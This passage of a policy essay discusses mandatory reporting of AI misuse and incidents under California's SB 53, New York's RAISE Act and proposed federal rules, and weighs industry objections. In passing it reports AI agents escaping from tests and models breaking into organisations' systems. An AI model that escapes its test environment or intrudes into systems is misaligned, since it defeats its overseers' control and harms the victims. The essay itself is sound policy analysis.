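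Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, blamed the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

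### The case for a wider duty

Developers choose which cases to publish, and several publish none. California's legislature gave a similar reason for passing SB 53, finding that not all developers report consistently or fully enough and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is therefore necessary. But the law's reporting duty covers almost none of the misuse that developers now describe voluntarily.

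Developers can also be slow to disclose. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents escaping from tests, often weeks or months after they happened. They disclosed some only after independent researchers had found out, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Those cases involved the developers' own failures, but a report about someone else's crimes can also show that a safeguard failed.

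A duty to report would also be fairer to developers that already disclose misuse. When Anthropic publishes a report on how criminals used Claude, the company attracts headlines that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. If every developer had to report the same events, a government could compare their reports, and a developer with no cases would have to explain whether it had no misuse or wasn't looking for it.

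A wider duty wouldn't necessarily help defenders. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention victims, other developers or ISACs. The public will get only a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. With the present thresholds, California's first summary could be nearly empty. To protect potential victims, a law would have to require developers to warn them or require officials to pass the warning on.

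Chinese law imposes a broader duty, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities. The Chinese labs that publish no threat reports may therefore be reporting misuse to their government privately. But the rules target unlawful content, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. A democratic country that wants developers to report misuse should list the harms it means rather than let officials decide later what "misuse" covers.

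### The industry's objections

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't oppose all mandatory reporting, but it warns about several ways of designing it badly.

**Vague thresholds make reports less useful.** If a law required developers to report any "significant misuse", a cautious company might report thousands of minor cases while another reported three. Officials would struggle to find the urgent cases or compare the companies. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, written with advice from the companies that must follow them.

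Careful drafting can mostly meet this objection. SB 53's thresholds are fairly concrete but so high that hardly anything reaches them. A lower threshold can be just as clear. For example, a law could require a report whenever a developer confirms that a user broke into another organisation's systems, or that a fraud took money from more than 100 people. Developers could report other cases as quarterly totals. A government could start with a fairly high threshold and lower it if the office receiving the reports could handle more.

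Biology is harder because risky work can look like ordinary medical research, as it did in Anthropic's five cases. Developers would report almost none of these cases if the law required proof of bad intent, but they would report many harmless researchers to the government if it covered every blocked request. The best trigger for a report may be a specialist's judgement that the work could help cause mass casualties. Specialists could easily disagree about that, so the Frontier Model Forum's worry about inconsistent reports would remain.

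Short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The Frontier Model Forum is mainly concerned about deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Anthropic was still working out the extent of the 2025 espionage operation after 72 hours, so a full report then would have contained a lot of guesswork.

A first report doesn't need to explain everything. California and New York require only four basic facts and let developers amend their reports. The EU code requires an initial report, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York's 72-hour deadline looks demanding but achievable, since Anthropic began notifying victims of break-ins by its own models about that quickly. A law should also protect honest mistakes in early reports. California's SB 53 already does something similar for public statements about catastrophic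 risk, since developers can't be fined for mistaken statements they made reasonably and in good faith.

Companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. Suppose OpenAI tells Google about a suspicious group, and Google searches its logs and finds that the group used Gemini to break into a hospital. If break-ins were reportable, Google would have to report what the tip led it to find. New York's wording makes this more likely, because the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, and a detailed tip alone might be enough.

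Drafting can solve part of this problem. A law could provide that sending a tip creates no new duty, and that the recipient's deadline starts only once it has confirmed the case in its own logs. OpenAI would then have no legal reason to withhold a tip, but Google might still prefer not to receive it, or not to investigate it thoroughly. A duty to investigate credible tips would help, though a regulator would struggle to check how thoroughly a company had searched. Protection from liability, covered in the previous section, would probably do more. The Frontier Model Forum gives no evidence of how much sharing would decrease, and its members also have an interest in avoiding new duties. This is still the strongest of the three objections, because better drafting can't remove a company's reason not to investigate.

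The Frontier Model Forum also points out that whoever receives a report may not be able to act on it. New York partly addresses this by charging large developers for the cost of running its new office, but a department that supervises banks and insurers may still not have many people who can judge a biology case. It can pass reports to other government bodies, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

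### What the federal government may change

No federal law appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, but members of Congress have drafted bills that would. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, the United States would lose the little mandatory reporting it has.

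The White House's AI task force is also working on reporting. An administration spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that members met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage companies in critical industries to disclose details of vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The spokesperson said the task force's vice chair, Defense Department official Emil Michael, also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes noted that the task force had a subcommittee for incident reporting and response, but that Reuters described only possible approaches, with no adopted rule or new legal protection.

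Victims' reports would be much more useful if officials could match them with developers' reports of the same attacks, for instance by the time of the attack and the servers involved. Neither state has to include a question about those servers on its reporting form.

Federal standards could also replace part of the state systems without Congress overriding state law. California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Even a federal guidance document could qualify. New York would still require a copy of each report when federal authorities receive it, but California could agree to receive none.
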